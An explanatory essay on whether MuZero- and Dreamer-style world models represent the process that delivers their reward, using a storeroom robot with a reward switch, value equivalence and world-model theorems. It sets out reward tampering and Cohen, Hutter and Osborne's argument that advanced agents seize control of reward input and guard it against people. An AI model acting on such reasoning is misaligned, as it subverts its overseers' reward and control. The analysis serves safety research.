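# Do MuZero-style and Dreamer-style world models represent the process that provides their reward?

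## How reward reaches a learning agent, and what it would mean to represent its source

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. Some agents also learn a model of the environment and use it to predict the consequences of actions before taking them. Two well-known examples are MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, and Dreamer, a family of agents from Danijar Hafner and colleagues. In both cases something outside the agent, such as a script, a sensor or a person at a keyboard, has to compute the reward and deliver it. This process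 is also part of the world, and it is not obvious whether the learned model would encode it along with the task.

### The loop, the model and the latent state

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks actions: for each situation it gives a probability to every available action. A good policy yields a high return, which is a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, defines the return at time t as

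Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a final reward of 1 with γ = 0.99. It counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and for 0.84 after 17. The value of a state is the return to expect from it under a given policy.

A world model is the learned part of an agent that predicts what will follow from its actions. A single observation is seldom enough to make that prediction. For example, a camera facing a shelf doesn't show a door behind the camera. The model therefore compresses the whole history of observations and actions into a vector called the latent state. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, writes the latent state as zₜ = φ(hₜ), where hₜ is the history, and the learned dynamics as p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ), the probability of the next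 latent state given the current one and an action. By applying the dynamics repeatedly, the model can predict the latent states that would follow a series of imagined actions, without new observations. Small networks called heads make predictions from the latent state, and one of them, the reward head, predicts reward.

MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), uses its model to search. Before each decision, it runs simulations of candidate actions in the model, 50 in Atari games and 800 in Go, and predicts reward, value and policy along the way. The third version of Dreamer, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), uses its model to generate short imagined trajectories, which train a policy network (the actor) and a value network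 (the critic). The actor then chooses real actions without any search. MuZero's model is trained to predict only reward, value and policy, an aim close to what researchers call value equivalence, while Dreamer's latent state must also let a decoder reconstruct the observation.

### Reward as a training target

Neither system feeds the reward to the network that builds the latent state. In Atari, MuZero's version of that network takes the last 32 screen frames and the last 32 actions as input. The reward goes into the replay buffer, a store of past experience. Later, the training code draws a stretch of that experience, runs the model forward along the actions the agent took, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, which combines three errors. These are the differences between the predicted and observed rewards, between the predicted policy and the result of the search, and between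 the predicted value and a target. In Atari, that target adds the observed rewards of the next several steps to the search's estimate of what follows. Observed rewards therefore shape the model through two parts of the loss, the reward error and the value error.

Dreamer follows the same pattern. Its encoder receives the current sensory input and a recurrent state, which depends on the previous latent state and action. The reward rₜ enters through the loss, chiefly as the term −ln p(rₜ | latent state), which decreases as the reward head assigns more probability to the reward received. In Murphy's general scheme for such agents, the state update likewise uses the old state, the action and the new observation, and only the learning algorithm uses the rewards.

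If reward is a separate input channel in these agents, it is an input to the training code. With the weights fixed, two histories with the same observations and actions therefore produce the same latent state, whatever rewards arrived along the way. In Dreamer, which samples part of the latent state, the probabilities are the same. A reward can affect the latent state gradually, through training, or indirectly, by leaving something visible in the observations.

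### The source of the number

Reinforcement learning theory places the computation of reward outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* does this even when the hardware that computes the reward is inside a robot's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The chapter treats the boundary between agent and environment as the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge, and says that an agent often knows a good deal about how its rewards are produced. *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) also places the generation of reward formally in the world. The formalism therefore allows a world model to include the source of reward.

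*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a notation that separates the source of reward from the task. Its reward process includes an implemented reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer, and the apparatus that collects the function's input. It may also include a way for the user to update the function. The reward is written as R(S; θ) (with a capital Θ in the original), where S is the state and θ is a parameter that determines which reward function is in force. Changing θ changes the reward while the task state stays the same, so θ can serve as the mechanism setting. In the paper's model of tampering, θ can itself change from one step to the next, depending on the state, the agent's action and the user.

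Suppose a robot in a storeroom can deliver one box per step. An outside computer gives it a reward of θ for each step with a delivery and 0 for each step without one. θ is 1 until the robot or a person presses a switch on the wall, and 10 after that. A lamp is dark when θ is 1 and lit when θ is 10. The robot's camera can see the boxes, the switch and the lamp, but not the computer. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, which both MuZero (in Atari) and Dreamer use, delivering a box at every step forever gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), or about 333. Pressing the switch first uses one step but raises every later reward, so the return is 10γ/(1 − γ), or about 3,323.

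Whether the model contains the switch matters because a planner can plan only with what its model contains. If the owners meant the switch for their own use, pressing it would be reward tampering, which means raising the reward by changing the process that provides it instead of doing the task. For Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Both conditions hold in the storeroom, but the planner compares plans by the scores it computes from its model. If the model leaves out the effect of the switch, "press, then deliver" scores about 332 against 333 for delivering straight away, because pressing adds a step without raising the predicted reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that, for a general-purpose agent, the computer that stores the reward is part of the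 agent's environment, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne have argued that a sufficiently capable planner will come to model such things. Even without the switch in its model, a robot could bump into it and, after enough high rewards, form a habit of pressing it.

### Number, rule and process

A world model in the storeroom could represent the expected reward and little else. If half the training data come from periods when θ is 1 and half from periods when θ is 10, and the lamp is broken throughout, the best single forecast of the reward for a delivery is 5.5, which is the correct average but an amount the computer never gives.

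A model could also represent something richer, the reward rule, which is the function from what happens in the task to the reward, such as "one per box and nothing otherwise". A model that has learned this rule, and not just a number for each familiar scene, will also predict the reward correctly for a box in an unfamiliar corner of the room. It can do this without representing the computer, because the rule is the same whether a script or a clerk counts the boxes. If θ stays at 1 throughout training, the model can learn only the rule from the rewards. The setting is then a constant that the reward head can absorb into its weights.

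To represent the process that provides reward, a model has to include θ as a variable that events in the world can change. A detailed model might include much more, such as where the computer stands and how its program counts boxes. Tracking θ is close to the minimum, and most of the evidence about real systems concerns that minimum.

### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers often look for information in a network with a probe, a small predictor trained on the network's internal states. A probe for the storeroom would take the latent state and guess whether θ is 1 or 10. Success would show that the latent state carries this information, but not that the reward head uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *What do your logits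 know?* (2026) treats this limit of probing as well established, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) had already questioned how much a good probe score reveals about how a network performs its task.

In one comparison of world models, how well a probe could read the present state said little about how well the models forecast. Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, tested two designs on a simulated physical system with hidden variables. A probe recovered the hidden state about equally well from both, with R² scores of 0.901 and 0.894, where 1 is perfect. They then trained versions of the two designs for a harder test, in which the model had to carry its latent state five steps forward under a given series of actions so that a readout could give the direction of a hidden velocity. One design scored 77%, while the other gave the same answer on all 500 test cases and scored 53%.

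In philosophy, *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) draws a similar distinction. It offers four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The traveller doesn't use this information, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. The lamp in the storeroom could be like the ink, in that a latent state might record its brightness because it is part of the picture, while the reward head still predicts 1 per box whether the lamp is dark or lit.

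Editing the internal state gives better evidence of use. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers used probes to find how a game-playing agent encoded certain concepts, then altered those encodings to force it to follow particular plans. One type of edit worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with roughly 30% for edits based on untrained probes. A second type worked in 56% to 81%. In the storeroom, one could take a latent state from a scene with a dark lamp, edit it until the probe's output changes from 1 to 10, and check whether the forecast reward for a delivery also rises.

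### Two tests

The setting test checks whether the latent state differs when only θ differs. For example, it might compare the latent states at two moments when the boxes and the robot are in the same places, but θ is 1 at the first and 10 at the second. Because these agents build the latent state from observations and actions, no model of this type can pass, however well trained, unless the setting has left some trace in them, such as a lit lamp or an earlier view of someone pressing the switch. A stricter version of the test also requires the forecast reward for a delivery to differ, which would show that the model uses the information.

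The switch test checks whether the model predicts that pressing the switch changes later reward. The experimenter starts with θ at 1 and runs the model forward twice, once through "press, then deliver" and once through "wait, then deliver". A model that represents the process should predict rewards of 0 and 10 for the first sequence and 0 and 1 for the second.

A model can forecast ordinary experience accurately and still fail the switch test. As Kim notes, a model that learns only to predict observed transitions can pick up correlations among events without learning what would happen under different actions. If a supervisor always pressed the switch at noon and the robot never touched it, the model could forecast the higher rewards from a clock on the wall and still predict no increase if the robot pressed the switch itself. Radha and Goktas measured a related failure. When they trained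 their model to match futures that had occurred, the part of its dynamics that depended on the action shrank to about 3% of the size of the rest, and its imagined futures hardly varied with the action. Training on simulated futures under freshly sampled actions made the two parts equal in size.

A model can pass either test without passing the other. A model that has seen many lit and dark lamps but never a press may forecast the right payment in each case, yet forecast no change from pressing the switch. A model that passes the switch test must predict different latent states after pressing and after waiting, because only the latent state can carry the effect of the press into later reward forecasts. But its encoder may ignore the lamp, in which case the model will forecast the wrong payment if a person presses the switch while the robot is out of the room.

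The lamp also complicates the setting test, because if the lamp and θ agree throughout the data, a model that tracks the lamp behaves identically to one that tracks θ. A burnt-out bulb would distinguish them. Once its observations show someone pressing the switch, a model that tracks θ should forecast 10 per box even though the lamp is still dark.

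## The argument that a capable planner will model where its reward comes from

The storeroom robot had a reason to press the switch only if its model included the effect of pressing it. Some researchers argue that a capable enough planner will learn to model the source of its reward even if no one designs it to. The argument is clearest for an idealised agent that no one could build.

### AIXI's single hypothesis for observations and rewards

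AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical description of an agent that plans as well as possible in an environment it knows nothing about. It considers every computer program that could be producing its experience. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs a sequence of observations and rewards. AIXI discards any program whose output conflicts with what has happened so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining programs, assuming it will choose equally well at every later step. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because the sum over all programs is uncomputable.

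In AIXI, the same program must output both the observations and the rewards. If a program reproduces every camera image but gets a single reward wrong, AIXI discards it. Every hypothesis therefore includes some account of what determines the reward. In the storeroom, a program that always predicts a reward of 1 per box fails the first time the reward is 10. A program that keeps predicting correctly needs a variable that changes when someone presses the switch, and that variable is equivalent to θ.

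A surviving program need not contain a computer. If θ has never changed, a short program can assign one unit of reward per box by a fixed rule. But a program that already simulates the building in detail to output the right images may contain the reward computer as part of the simulation. It then needs only a few more bits to specify where in the simulated world to read the reward. It could read the reward from the boxes or from the machine that counts them, and both may fit past experience.

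MuZero and Dreamer do not require their models to predict reward as accurately. A wrong prediction adds to the training loss but does not eliminate the model, so a network can end up predicting an average, such as 5.5 per box.

### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, base an argument about tampering on the choice of where to read off the reward. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 according to how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent can explain its rewards with either of two models. In the box model, written μ^dist (for "distal"), the reward equals the number on the box. In the camera model, written μ^prox (for "proximal"), it equals the number in the camera's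 image.

As long as nothing has ever come between the camera and the box, both models give the same probability to everything the agent has experienced. Bayes' rule then gives

P(μ^prox | data) / P(μ^dist | data) = P(μ^prox) / P(μ^dist)

because the data are equally likely under each. However much experience of this kind the agent collects, it ends with the odds it started with.

The agent could test which model is right by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The box model predicts that the reward will still be whatever the box shows, while the camera model predicts a reward of 1. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, 1,000 steps remain, and the agent gives the camera model a probability of 10%. If the camera model is right, the paper adds 0.4 per step, or about 400 in total, so the expected gain is about 40. The agent might lose only a step or two of reward while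 fetching the paper, so a planner that reasons this way will try it.

In this set-up the reward does pass through the camera, so the experiment refutes the box model. From then on, the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the lens. In a popular account that The Decoder reprinted, Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that never stops trying to make this more secure, because it can always use more energy to guard the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and people. The abstract of the 2022 paper describes the underlying problem as a confusion between a message and what the message refers to. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

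The argument rests on six assumptions, which in paraphrase are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at generating hypotheses about how an unknown environment works.
2. When it plans under uncertainty, it understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the box model over the camera model.
4. Both models imply that the experiment is cheap.
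5. If no theoretical argument could conceivably rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably bring it about.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a contest, if winning is possible.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the experiment and the tampering. Assumptions 5 and 6 extend the conclusion to an agent that secures its reward against human resistance.

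Cohen defended the assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In support of assumption 1, the essay argues that an agent treating a depressed patient could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it were at least as good at forming hypotheses about the source of the depression. Cohen also estimates how often the assumptions might fail among very advanced agents whose makers take no steps to avoid the assumptions, deliberately leaning towards optimism about human survival. The essay gives a 10% chance that assumption 1 fails for at least 5% of such agents, a 40% chance that assumption 2 fails for at least 40% of them, and a 10% chance that every such agent violates at least one assumption. These are personal judgements, but they show that Cohen regards hypothesis generation as one of the safer parts of the argument for advanced agents.

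### How far MuZero and Dreamer meet the assumptions

Hypothesis generation is the weakest part of the argument when it is applied to MuZero and Dreamer. Each agent has one world model with one set of weights. Dreamer's sampled latent states can express uncertainty about the current state or what will happen next, but they all come from the same learned dynamics. Neither agent maintains both a box model and a camera model with a probability for each. If the camera has always had a clear view, the two models make the same predictions on all the training data, and the network will learn some function that fits both. Its prediction for a sheet of paper in front of the lens depends on how that function happens to generalise.

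Assumption 2 also requires an agent to weigh the value of an experiment, and neither agent does this. MuZero explores by adding random noise at the start of its search and by sampling among the moves it has searched. Dreamer's training objective gives its actor a small bonus for acting unpredictably. Dreamer can learn to look behind a door if its experience contains cases where looking paid off. Learning this way is different from working out, before any such case, that two explanations of the reward disagree and that a sheet of paper could be used to find out which is correct.

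Even if one of these agents covered the camera by accident, it would respond slowly to the resulting reward. AIXI conditions on past rewards as well as past observations, so a single surprising reward changes its next decision. In standard MuZero and Dreamer, the reward affects decisions only after training changes the network's weights. Also feeding past rewards to the network would remove this delay.

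The remaining assumptions depend partly on the task. In Go, MuZero chooses among 361 points and a pass, and none of these moves can alter the program that scores the game. It therefore cannot run the experiment in assumption 4, and its set of actions is far too limited for assumption 5. A robot in a building with a camera, a box and some paper may satisfy both. The architecture alone does not favour either explanation when both fit the data, so whether the robot has the bias that assumption 3 rules out is an empirical question.

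The argument therefore gives a reason to expect much more capable planners to model the mechanism that provides their reward, but it doesn't imply that MuZero or Dreamer does so.

### Whether a trained agent aims at reward

Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent is trying to obtain reward. The alignment researcher Alex Turner and others have disputed this for trained agents in general. In their view, reward is a quantity the training algorithm uses to make some behaviour more likely, and the trained agent may pursue something that accompanied reward in training, such as boxes on a loading bay, rather than reward itself. Such a robot might understand how the switch works and still leave it alone.

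Turner accepts that AIXI is different, because it is defined to choose actions by expected reward, and that agents which explicitly plan for predicted reward can be different for the same reason. This exception matters here because MuZero's search and the training of Dreamer's actor both use explicit reward predictions to favour actions with high predicted returns.

In the follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen replies that the objectors have misread the claim, which is only that an advanced agent will probably consider the camera model among others. Cohen grants that an agent convinced of the box model is, in one sense, not trying to maximise reward, but argues that an agent that had to do well in many unfamiliar settings, such as a series of new video games, would need to treat reward as evidence about how to get more of it.

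The objectors point out that humans learn by reinforcement but mostly don't set out to maximise dopamine, the brain chemical often associated with reward. Cohen answers that humans also have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, which they did not learn from reward, so humans are poor evidence about pure reinforcement learners. Turner's side allows that genes fix some reward circuits in advance, but doubts that genes could attach a drive directly to a concept the brain has to learn, such as death. MuZero and Dreamer have no such innate drives, so the human case is weak evidence about them either way.

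Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, has proposed that when reward arrives, learning raises the value of the concepts active in the agent's world model at the time. If a robot receives a reward of 10 for delivering a box under a lit lamp, the added value might go to boxes, to the lamp or to both. It can go to "the number the computer sends" only if the model already has something like that concept. On this account, an agent must model the reward mechanism before it can want to control it, and it may not want to even then.

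*Reward Function Design* points out that an actor-critic system like Dreamer scores a plan with its learned value function, because the true reward isn't available until the agent has acted. Training pulls the learned values towards the true reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in unfamiliar ones, and an inventive plan is likely to lead somewhere unfamiliar. In the storeroom, the learned networks alone would score the first plan to press the switch. If the model didn't represent θ, that score could be high or low for reasons unrelated to the computer.

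These objections mostly concern the agent's goals. They don't settle whether its model represents the reward mechanism, because a model could represent that mechanism in full while the agent pursued something else.

### What competence at many goals requires

More recent work starts from what an agent can do, without assuming what it wants. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The result applies even to agents without an explicit world model, because the proof extracts the model from the agent's choices.

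The environment consists of a finite set of states, a set of at least two actions, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. These probabilities stay fixed, the agent can see the state, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the shelf, then in the next step be holding a box", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent is competent to depth n with failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For depths above 1, the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

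|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the storeroom robot grips a box successfully 70% of the time, and someone wants to infer this rate from its choices. They give it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. In ten attempts, it can commit to getting at most r successes or to getting more than r. Its first action shows which it has chosen. An optimal agent picks the more likely option, so at r = 6 it bets on more than six successes (65% probability), and at r = 7 it bets on at most seven (62%). The value of r at which its bet changes, here 7, is the median number of successes. Any grip probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same change, and longer series of attempts narrow this range.

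Ten attempts of this kind make a goal of depth 21. For an optimal agent and P = 0.7, the bound on the error is about 0.14 at that depth and about 0.014 at depth 2,001. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 2,001 is also about 0.001, so the agent need not distinguish an event that happens once in a thousand attempts from one that never happens. A very competent agent's model could therefore leave out a sensor that occasionally miscounts boxes. Richens and colleagues also prove that, for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, optimal behaviour implies nothing about the transition probabilities.

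They also tested the method on agents that broke the assumptions. These agents learned from random experience in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every one of them failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

The environment in the theorem has no reward function, so the reward mechanism can enter only as part of the state. This is easy to do by listing θ alongside the positions of the boxes. But the theorem would still not cover the storeroom described earlier, because the proof needs every state to be reachable from every other, and θ never returns to 1 after the first press. Many real ways of tampering with a reward system might also be irreversible. If a second press restores the old setting, the theorem applies, and an agent competent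 at every goal, including goals about θ, must have learned what the switch does.

The theorem applies to the mechanism only when some of the agent's goals depend on it, so competence at deliveries alone would not be enough. Two storerooms could be identical except that the switch is disconnected in one. If every goal concerns boxes, the same policy is optimal in both rooms, so nobody could infer from that policy whether the switch works.

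A goal of maximising reward does depend on it, but a single goal reveals much less than a large family of goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much a policy that is optimal for one reward function reveals about an unknown environment. With n states and m actions, and every set of transition probabilities equally likely beforehand, it reveals exactly n log m bits. They assume that the agent sees the state, that it chooses deterministically based only on the current state, and that reward depends on the state. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description needs 1,900 separate probabilities.

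In the storeroom example, with γ = 0.997, pressing the switch takes one step and is worthwhile whenever the new reward per box is above 1/γ, or about 1.003. An observer who sees an optimal robot press the switch can infer that the reward will rise above that level, but not that it will rise to 10.

Standard MuZero and Dreamer agents are closer to this case than to the one in the main theorem, because they usually learn to maximise one reward function at a time. The theorem also concerns information in the policy. As Richens and colleagues note, it does not show that the agent uses this information to plan, so it doesn't establish that the information is in the agent's explicit world model.

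### When the agent cannot see the mechanism

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees everything, but the reward computer in the storeroom is out of the camera's view. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows the agent to choose at random. The failure rate must then be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would reveal nothing and still achieve half of the best possible success rate. Below that limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

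An agent can be forced to know about states it can't see because Cifuentes defines the goals in terms of the true states, not the agent's observations. A robot that wanders at random will eventually reach any given state and try any given action there, and it can succeed without noticing. Only its first decision, when it commits to a bet, requires knowledge. To bet well on how often pressing the switch changes θ, the robot must have the right probability, even if the lamp is broken and the computer is behind a wall.

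This conclusion fails if the goals refer only to observations. In the extreme case Cifuentes gives, every state looks the same and the optimal policies do not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover the probabilities from the policies. Cifuentes also warns that the result might not hold if delay is penalized, since random wandering is optimal only when there is no such penalty. MuZero and Dreamer both penalize delay by discounting later rewards.

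Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, show that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must encode a model of how its observations evolve. They assume that the environment can return to its starting conditions, so one can recreate the same history and query the agent repeatedly. This is a weaker conclusion than that the agent models the hidden process behind its observations, because different processes can produce the same observations.

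*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to the setting test. Its agent bets on whether some event will occur in its future observations after a given series of actions. Suppose two histories end with the same image, but "yes" is the correct bet with probability at least 90% after one and at most 10% after the other. An agent whose memory merges the two histories must bet the same way on both, so it wins half the time on average when it could have won 90% of the time. That is about 44% below the best possible win rate. Low average regret, meaning a small average shortfall from the best possible result, therefore requires the memory to keep such histories apart. Unlike the original theorem, this result needs good performance only on average.

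Nayebi applies the result to environments that switch between hidden regimes. If two regimes call for opposite bets, and the agent meets both often enough, its memory has to track which one is in force. The mechanism setting θ is such a regime. The reasoning uses only the probability that each bet comes true, so it also works for bets about future rewards. If the lamp is broken, a robot that has seen someone press the switch should bet that the next delivery will bring a reward of 10, and a robot that hasn't should bet on a reward of 1. To do well in both cases, a robot has to remember whether it saw the press.

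Yes-or-no bets do not reveal everything the agent predicts. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best yes-or-no bets are always the same even though the underlying probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, one has to let the agent choose between the same bet and lotteries with a range of known odds, and see where its choice switches. A memory good enough for yes-or-no bets may therefore record that θ has gone up without supporting an accurate forecast of the payment.

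An agent still doesn't have to track a setting that no bet depends on, or one that leaves no trace in its history. MuZero's reward loss works somewhat like a series of bets on the next few rewards, but only for the actions the agent took. If nobody pressed the switch in the training data, the loss includes no bet on what pressing it would do.

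## MuZero's training objective and what it allows the model to leave out

MuZero's world model learns about the source of reward only through its training loss, which compares the model's predictions with what happened along sequences of actions the agent took. Two models that predict these sequences equally well have the same loss, even if only one of them represents the mechanism that produces the reward. How much of that mechanism the model has to represent therefore depends on what the loss measures and which actions appear in the data.

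### Three networks and a tree search

MuZero's representation network, h, turns past observations into a latent state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). Its dynamics network, g, takes a latent state and an imagined action and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state:

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

The superscript counts imagined steps, so s³ is the latent state after three imagined actions. The prediction network, f, maps each latent state to a policy and a value, pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ). The reward head is part of the dynamics network, g. In the original MuZero, g is deterministic, so it gives a single next latent state for each action even when the real outcome is uncertain.

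The search builds a tree of imagined futures with s⁰ at the root. Each simulation walks down the tree, and at each node it takes the action with the highest sum of two terms. The first is the average return that earlier simulations found through that action, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second is a bonus that is proportional to the policy output's probability for the action and shrinks as more simulations take it. When a simulation takes an action not yet tried from that node, g computes the reward and the new latent state, and f computes a policy and a value there. The program then adds up the discounted rewards along the path and the value at the end, and updates the averages on the way back to the root. After the last simulation, MuZero samples its real action, favouring the actions the search visited most.

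MuZero computes only the root state of its search tree from an observation and generates every state below it with the dynamics function g, so a longer search can't reveal an effect of pressing that g leaves out.

### The loss and its targets

In training, the program computes s⁰ at the start of a stored stretch of experience and applies g once for each of the next K recorded actions, which researchers call unrolling the model. As Schrittwieser and colleagues define it, the loss is

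Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖w‖²

where u is the observed reward, z is the value target, π is the policy that the search produced, and w stands for the networks' weights. The last term is a small penalty on large weights. K was 5 in all the experiments.

No term compares the latent state with the observation. The latent state need not contain enough information to redraw the screen, and it need not match the true state of the game. There is also no term that compares one latent state with another, as Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, point out. After three imagined steps, s³ can be quite unlike the latent state that h would compute from the real observation three steps later. (Some later agents add a loss that ties the two together.)

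In Go, chess and shogi, the only outside information in the targets is the result of the game, which counts as −1, 0 or +1. The value target z is that result, and the reward term drops out because there are no rewards before the end. In Atari, u is the points scored at each step, and the value target is

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

with n = 10. The last part, ν, is the search's own estimate of the value ten steps later. Using an estimate in place of the rewards still to come is known as bootstrapping. It lets training start before the game is over, and it also lets information about distant rewards spread backwards over many updates. The target for the fifth imagined step includes observed rewards up to 15 steps after the start of the stretch.

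### Value equivalence

Since nothing ties the latent state to the observation, one needs some other standard for when such a model is good enough. The usual one starts from the Bellman update. Let v be a guess at the value of every state. For a policy π, the update replaces the guess with

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

where a is the action that π picks in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. The new guess is the expected reward for one step plus the discounted old guess for wherever that step leads. Repeating the update turns any starting guess into the true value function of the policy.

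In the storeroom, for example, if we ignore everything except the lamp, there are two states, dark (θ = 1) and lit (θ = 10), and two actions, deliver and press. With a discount factor of 0.9, delivering forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in the dark state and 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 in the lit state. If v consists of these two values, one update in the dark state gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for a policy that delivers there, the same as before. For a policy that presses there, it gives 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90, the value of pressing once and then delivering forever.

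A model without θ has only one state, in which delivering forever is worth 10. Pressing the switch first is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 in this model, so a planner that uses it will not press the switch.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

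T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

where T and T̃ are the Bellman updates under the two models. If every episode starts with θ at 1, the model without θ is value equivalent to the real room for all policies that never press, because such policies never leave the dark state. A policy that presses is needed to separate them. The functions matter too. If v is 50 in both states, the update for pressing is 0 + 0.9 × 50 = 45 with or without θ, so the difference appears only with a function that gives the two states different numbers.

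Adding policies or functions can only shrink the class of acceptable models, since each addition gives a model another equation to satisfy. The true model satisfies every equation, so it is always in the class, and it is the only member when all policies and all functions are included. Grimm and colleagues also show that when the rewards are known and there are finitely many states and actions, one policy per action is enough to identify the true model, provided the functions are varied enough. With fewer independent policies than actions, the effects of some actions remain undetermined however many functions one adds. The storeroom has four transition probabilities, one for each action in each state, giving the chance that the lamp is lit afterward. Policies that never press can determine the two for delivering but not the two for pressing.

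This freedom helps when a model is too small to capture everything. In one set of experiments, Grimm and colleagues collected data with a random policy in small test environments and limited how complex the learned transitions could be. They compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to maximize the probability of the observed transitions. Planning with the value-equivalent models gave better policies, especially under the tightest limits. A small model that must account for everything in the storeroom could use most of its capacity on the shelves and walls, whereas training on values strongly favors representing a lamp that covers a few pixels if the lamp changes the reward tenfold.

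### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition leaves open which functions to use. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes this choice by applying the Bellman update infinitely many times, so that every function converges to the policy's value function. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the environment.

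Under this definition, many different models can qualify even when the set contains every policy. If part of the state never affects the value of any policy, a model can give that part any behaviour. In the storeroom, this applies to the reward computer's location, the language of its program and the colour of its case. It doesn't apply to θ, because delivering forever is worth 10 under one setting and 100 under the other. A model that is properly value equivalent for all policies has to reproduce that difference, so it needs something that distinguishes the two settings. It can permanently leave out the rest of the machinery.

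The imagined steps of such a model can also differ from real ones. Grimm and colleagues randomly sampled a properly value-equivalent model for a four-room grid and followed the best policy in it. The simulated agent often moved diagonally, which the real environment doesn't permit, yet the model gave the correct value for every policy. MuZero's model is somewhat more constrained because its reward term applies to each reward on the path separately.

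If a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, planning in it gives a policy that is optimal in the real environment. The guarantee can fail if even one policy is missing from the set, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may give it the wrong value. This happens in the storeroom when the set contains only policies that never press.

### Which policies MuZero's loss covers

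*Proper Value Equivalence* also connects these definitions to MuZero. For some constant C,

C · E[MuZero's loss] ≥ (proper value equivalence error for π)²

where π is the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data. Making the loss small therefore forces the model to give roughly the right value to that one policy. The derivation simplifies MuZero. It leaves out the policy term, uses squared errors, treats the search's value as equal to the network's, and makes a mild assumption about how value errors are spread over states.

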